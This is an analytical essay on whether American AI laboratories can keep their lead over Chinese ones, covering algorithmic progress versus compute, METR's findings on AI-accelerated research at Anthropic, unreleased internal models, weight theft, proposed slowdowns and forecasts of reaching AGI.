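An advantage in chips matters less if better methods contribute more to capability than chips do, and in December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that they do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that get more from the same compute, has dominated the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations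 to train, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan also compared two measures of OpenAI's models, loss and a capability score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. The capability score is Anthropic's version of Epoch's ECI.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
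| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but reinforcement learning put o1 more than 15 points ahead. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, predicted text better than both but still scored below o1. This is good evidence that a new kind of training mattered more than model size in that period. Compute may still have mattered, because reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of it.

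One argument that China can catch up is that 10²⁶ operations is a modest amount of compute. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the site could do that much in about five weeks. Poor software might double the time, but one Chinese data centre could still train a model with that much compute. Chinese companies would also need Anthropic's methods, which may reach them because methods tend to spread.

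*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year among models from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have enough to match the leader's model after eight to 12 months. The Institute for Progress reached a similar estimate of 13 months from how capability has grown with compute. It thinks distillation explains why the observed lag is only about half that.

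The lead could last even if all of Kaplan's figures are right, because the methods may have come from thousands of experiments on Anthropic's chips. In that case, the small final run is a poor measure of the compute needed to develop them. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic also has reason to keep its methods private, and it is harder for a rival to copy a training recipe from a model's answers than to copy a style of reasoning.

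The 10²⁶ figure is also limited, since it covers most of the year's Claude models but not all. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took the figure as bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, but a reader replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might have used more compute.

Size may also be regaining importance. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. He had judged Kimi K3 to be further behind in pre-training than in later stages. If the next gains come from pre-training, Chinese laboratories may find them harder to match than the gains from reasoning were.

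### When AI does the research

The argument for a growing lead depends on AI doing part of the research. A model writes the code for an experiment, runs it, reads the results and proposes another. Researchers can then test more ideas, which helps them build a better model that can do more of the next round of research.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from the nonprofit METR, which published its findings on 5 November 2026 after Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it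 from continuing.

METR also concluded that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) reports that in August Claude was running 26 percent of the research and development work measured by an experimental Anthropic index, completing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

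METR studied one company, and Anthropic redacted much of the report, including parts about possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that matters most for the future. The doubling is still much better evidence than the share of code that Claude writes.

Epoch measured progress of 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the same lag is a gap of about 16 points, which is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4o and o1 in Kaplan's figures.

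The lag stays at seven months only if the follower also doubles its pace seven months after the leader does. The table shows other cases, each starting from the 8-point gap when the leader doubles its pace.

| Follower's pace, points a year | Gap after one year | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 28 at once | 8 points | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Doubles to 28 after seven months | 16 points | 7 months | 7 months |
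| Rises to 21 at once | 15 points | 6.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Stays at 14 | 22 points | 9.5 months | 15.5 months |

The pattern to watch for is in the third row, where the follower's lag gets slightly shorter over the first year while its disadvantage in ability nearly doubles. The lag grows only later.

Followers can keep up even when progress at the frontier doubles in speed. Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024. That speed-up came largely from reasoning models, which Chinese laboratories soon learned to train. A speed-up from running large numbers of capable automated researchers would be harder to copy, because a rival would need both the models and the chips to run them.

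Chinese companies have fairly good models for automating AI research, which is mostly software work, because their models are closest to the American ones in coding. Their researchers can also use Claude through resellers. Getting enough chips is the greater difficulty, as Moonshot's suspended subscriptions suggest. Automation would also reduce the value of China's growing supply of researchers. If a laboratory can start another thousand automated researchers whenever it has the chips, it is limited by compute, most of which is in the United States.

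Researchers disagree about how far this process could go. Some expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI at an increasing rate without any new chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models progress in algorithms as driven by investment in compute, and assumes that no such explosion occurs. Davidson accepts that an explosion is less likely if many methods pay off only at large scale, but thinks the effect is small. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the lead would grow roughly as fast as the difference in chips allows. If explosive growth is possible, even a lead of a few months could be decisive, because the leader would reach it first and might be far ahead by the time its rivals did.

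### Models the public never sees

Comparisons of released models can't show how large the lead is now. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

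Kaplan's charts, which include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, support part of this. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR's doubling also depends on unreleased models, since progress looks much steadier when only released models are counted.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased American models, because Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. A public lag of seven months would then be nine in reality. The estimate is the author's personal judgement, and the right number changes with every release. At the faster pace of 28 points a year, two months are worth nearly 5 points.

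A withheld model also gives rivals less to learn from. They can't train on its answers, measure their own models against it or find out which new abilities are possible. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work at all, whether through distillation, cheap second-hand training tasks or leaked ideas. The true lag could move toward that figure if American companies kept their best models internal, although some ideas would still leak as researchers talk and change jobs.

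A company that chooses secrecy gives up revenue it would have spent on chips, along with whatever it would have learned from customers. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Dario Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He must have meant the lead in models people could use, because Anthropic's own researchers had Mythos throughout.

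### What could undo the lead

Theft would be the fastest way to catch up. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model and wouldn't need to reconstruct it from its answers. The thief's lag would drop to almost nothing that day, then grow again unless the thief had enough chips to use the model for research. Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date or the delay.

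Ideas get out more slowly, but they are harder to guard. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. So Anthropic evidently thinks a rival with fewer chips could use at least some of the ideas behind the speed-up. A leaked method for automating research would be more valuable than a leaked detail of one model, because it would keep producing improvements.

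American laboratories might also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow development so that safety work could catch up. In November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and asked Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that laboratories would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough.

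The effect of a delay on the American lead depends on whether it applies to public release or internal use. Delaying public release leaves research inside the laboratory largely unaffected and gives rivals less to copy, so it might even widen the true gap, according to ChinaTalk. Delaying internal use directly slows research that uses one model to help build the next. But with a 90-day wait, American researchers would still be using newer models than any built by a rival seven months behind.

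The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth a lead of 13 months. If so, each halving of that advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months, and American laboratories that gave up half their compute would still be about ten months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued similarly in November 2025 that the cost of safety measures was very small compared with a tenfold advantage in compute, which it valued at one to two years.

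If American laboratories stopped work completely, Chinese laboratories could catch up with the last American models, including the withheld ones, in perhaps nine months. They would then probably slow down, because they would have nobody to follow, but they would be in front. A government could also impose a stop without planning one, as happened on a small scale with the June suspension of Mythos and Fable, which lasted less than three weeks. To lose the lead this way, the United States would have to keep all of its leading laboratories idle for most of a year.

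### Forecasts of who gets there first

People who predict the winner of the "AI race" rarely say where it ends. The most specific recent predictions use quite different finishing lines:

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang | China "is going to win" | Not defined |
| January 2026 | Lin Junyang | At most a 20% chance for a Chinese company within three to five years | Leading the world in AI |
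| January 2026 | Yao Shunyu of Tencent | A "quite high" chance over the same period | Leading the world in AI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | America 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, if Washington tightens its controls | Capability of the best models |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | Two to three years away, no country named | AGI, in the sense of human-level AI |
| November 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Possibly less than a year away, by simple extrapolation from Anthropic's progress | AI that fully automates its own improvement |

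None of them gives odds on which country will reach AGI first. Lin and Yao were talking about being the best at a given date. A Chinese company could be the best in 2030 even if an American one had built a human-level system in 2028. Mowshowitz's milestone is narrower than Hassabis's in one way, since a system could automate AI research and still be poor at other work. Automated AI research would probably come first, and whoever achieved it would have a large advantage in reaching the other milestones.

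Forecasters' dates for advanced AI matter more here than their opinions of China. Hassabis expects human-level AI between late 2028 and late 2029. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, it would still be making only a small fraction of Nvidia's output by then. An American laboratory would very likely be first unless someone stole its work or a long halt stopped it. The congressional commission uses a stricter standard, AI that is better than the sharpest human minds at everything, and meeting it could take until well into the 2030s. By then China may have far more memory, stacked chips and a much larger generation of experienced researchers, in which case today's difference in compute would be a poor guide to who gets there first.
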